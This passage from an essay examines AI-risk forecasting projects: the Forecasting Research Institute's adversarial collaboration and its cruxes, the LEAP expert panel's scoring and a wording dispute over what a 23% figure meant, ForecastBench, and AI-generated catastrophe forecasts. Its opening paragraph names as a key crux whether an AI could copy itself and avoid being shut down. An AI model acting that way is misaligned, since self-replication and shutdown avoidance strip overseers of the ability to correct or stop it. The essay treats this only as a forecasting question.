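The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. To measure how much a crux would change those estimates, the institute asked people to estimate the risk if the answer was yes and if it was no.

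Even a good crux may not bring people's estimates closer together, as an example with invented numbers shows. A worried person who puts the risk at 20% thinks yes and no equally likely, and would move to 24% after a yes and 16% after a no. A sceptic who puts it at 0.12% gives yes a 10% chance, and would move to 0.6% after a yes and about 0.07% after a no. A yes would multiply the sceptic's estimate by five but widen the gap between the two from 19.9 percentage points to 23.4, while a no would narrow it to about 15.9.

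In the real project, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair. At that rate, halving the disagreement would take about 14 unrelated cruxes, and answers to questions about AI are seldom unrelated. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that nobody will observe by 2030.

The two camps were much closer on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed far more about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

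A commenter on the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it, especially as its proponents may be attached to a story in which they are among the most important people in history. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. The point about motive is fair, but a good record in geopolitics had not made superforecasters accurate about AI. Both groups may also have had social reasons to hold their positions, since one of the most informative cruxes for each was whether their own peers would change their minds.

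An adversarial collaboration can expose a bias held by one side, because the other side has reason to attack it. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped choose the worried participants. If people in the foundation's circle exaggerated the danger, the sceptics could object, and their estimate of 0.12% appeared in the report beside the worried group's 20%. But the method couldn't remove such a bias, because neither side had to change its estimate. It would also miss a bias that both camps shared. Both thought AI will probably surpass people at most work by 2100, and if that is wrong, no one in the project had a reason to say so.

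The Forecasting Research Institute's public files, *adversarial-collab*, contain the analysis code and each participant's forecasts under an alias, so readers can check whether the best crux depends on one or two unusual participants. The study also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's largest project gathers forecasts repeatedly, so it can score early ones while panelists make new ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who began answering monthly surveys in June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. Open Philanthropy and a private donor, Craig Falls, supported the work. Epoch AI, one of the best-represented policy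 organisations on the panel, gets most of its donations from Open Philanthropy.

Some early forecasts already look far too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Models reached 94% in September 2026. Part of the gap is due to Epoch correcting faulty problems in the test between the forecasts and that result.

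The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI had done so by the autumn of 2026, so the median expert's squared error is 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts, who said more than 81%, score below 0.04, and the least confident quarter, who said less than 30%, score above 0.49. Forecasts for 2040 can be scored early only if the event happens. A low probability for something that doesn't happen can't be scored until 2040, so the early results favour people who gave higher probabilities.

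The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert had also predicted a best score of only 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a standard 95% interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low for the published score, but it may have been closer to what the models could do.

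The panelists have since raised their expectations somewhat. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Most people's ratings changed by less than one level.

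In 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, although the panelists were really forecasting when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute used the panel's judgement because there would otherwise be no agreed way to decide the answer. But if the panelists share a mistaken idea of AGI, it will affect both their forecast and their judgement of whether AGI exists.

### What the 23% meant

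A question of this kind caused the first public dispute over the panel. The survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In the report's first release, Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance that the world would best match the rapid scenario. They contrasted it with the bolder predictions of AI company leaders.

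Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch within days. One of the report's authors soon promised to add the missing words "best matching" but at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities. The critic titotal, who had already critiqued the AI 2027 model, then explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of panelists is not the probability of an event. Bouchard had made the same point with the example of an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

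The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. The expert should predict a share of

$$0.23\times0.90+0.77\times0.20\approx0.36$$

or 36%. Conversely, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a chance of only about 4%. Nobody can recover the experts' real beliefs from the published average without knowing what each of them thought of the panel. Many probably answered the simpler question anyway. At least one superforecaster later admitted having done so.

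The institute corrected the wording in the report and in its online announcement, and added a dated note to the announcement. It defended the question by saying that it can score a prediction about votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question. titotal suggested asking both. The institute also said that the error had no large effect on its main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the 18-question report.

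Bouchard's other objection led to no such change. Even the "slow" scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. An author replied that "best matching" covered such cases and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If both are true, people with very different expectations were choosing the same answer.

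### Were the superforecasters "bullish"?

In February 2026 the institute published a summary of forecasts about ForecastBench, its test of how well AI predicts events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary had left out a passage from the full report in which many forecasters warned that the milestone might mean little. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concerned weather, sports or financial data, and the institute tested several AI systems every two weeks. If a slightly inferior system had a 2% chance of passing each test by luck, the chance of at least one pass in 50 independent tests would be 64%.

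Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an obvious interest in AI not replacing them. But its complaint was easy to check because the institute had published the full report. The summary gave an accurate date but did omit much of the reasoning. It mentioned that people debated the significance of the achievement, but didn't explain why.

The date itself was too late. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. Good Judgment's doubts about ForecastBench's old human baseline don't apply to the Metaculus Cup result.

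The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to use AI to forecast distant risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of catastrophic events. According to the paper, the expert panel thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. The paper contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

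These automated forecasts are cheap enough to repeat constantly, but as in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show whether long-run forecasts are right. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how AI's forecasting skill declines on less traditional questions. Using several models may not help much if they learned from largely the same human writing, since they could all repeat the same mistake. The companies that build the models also have a stake in how dangerous people think AI is.
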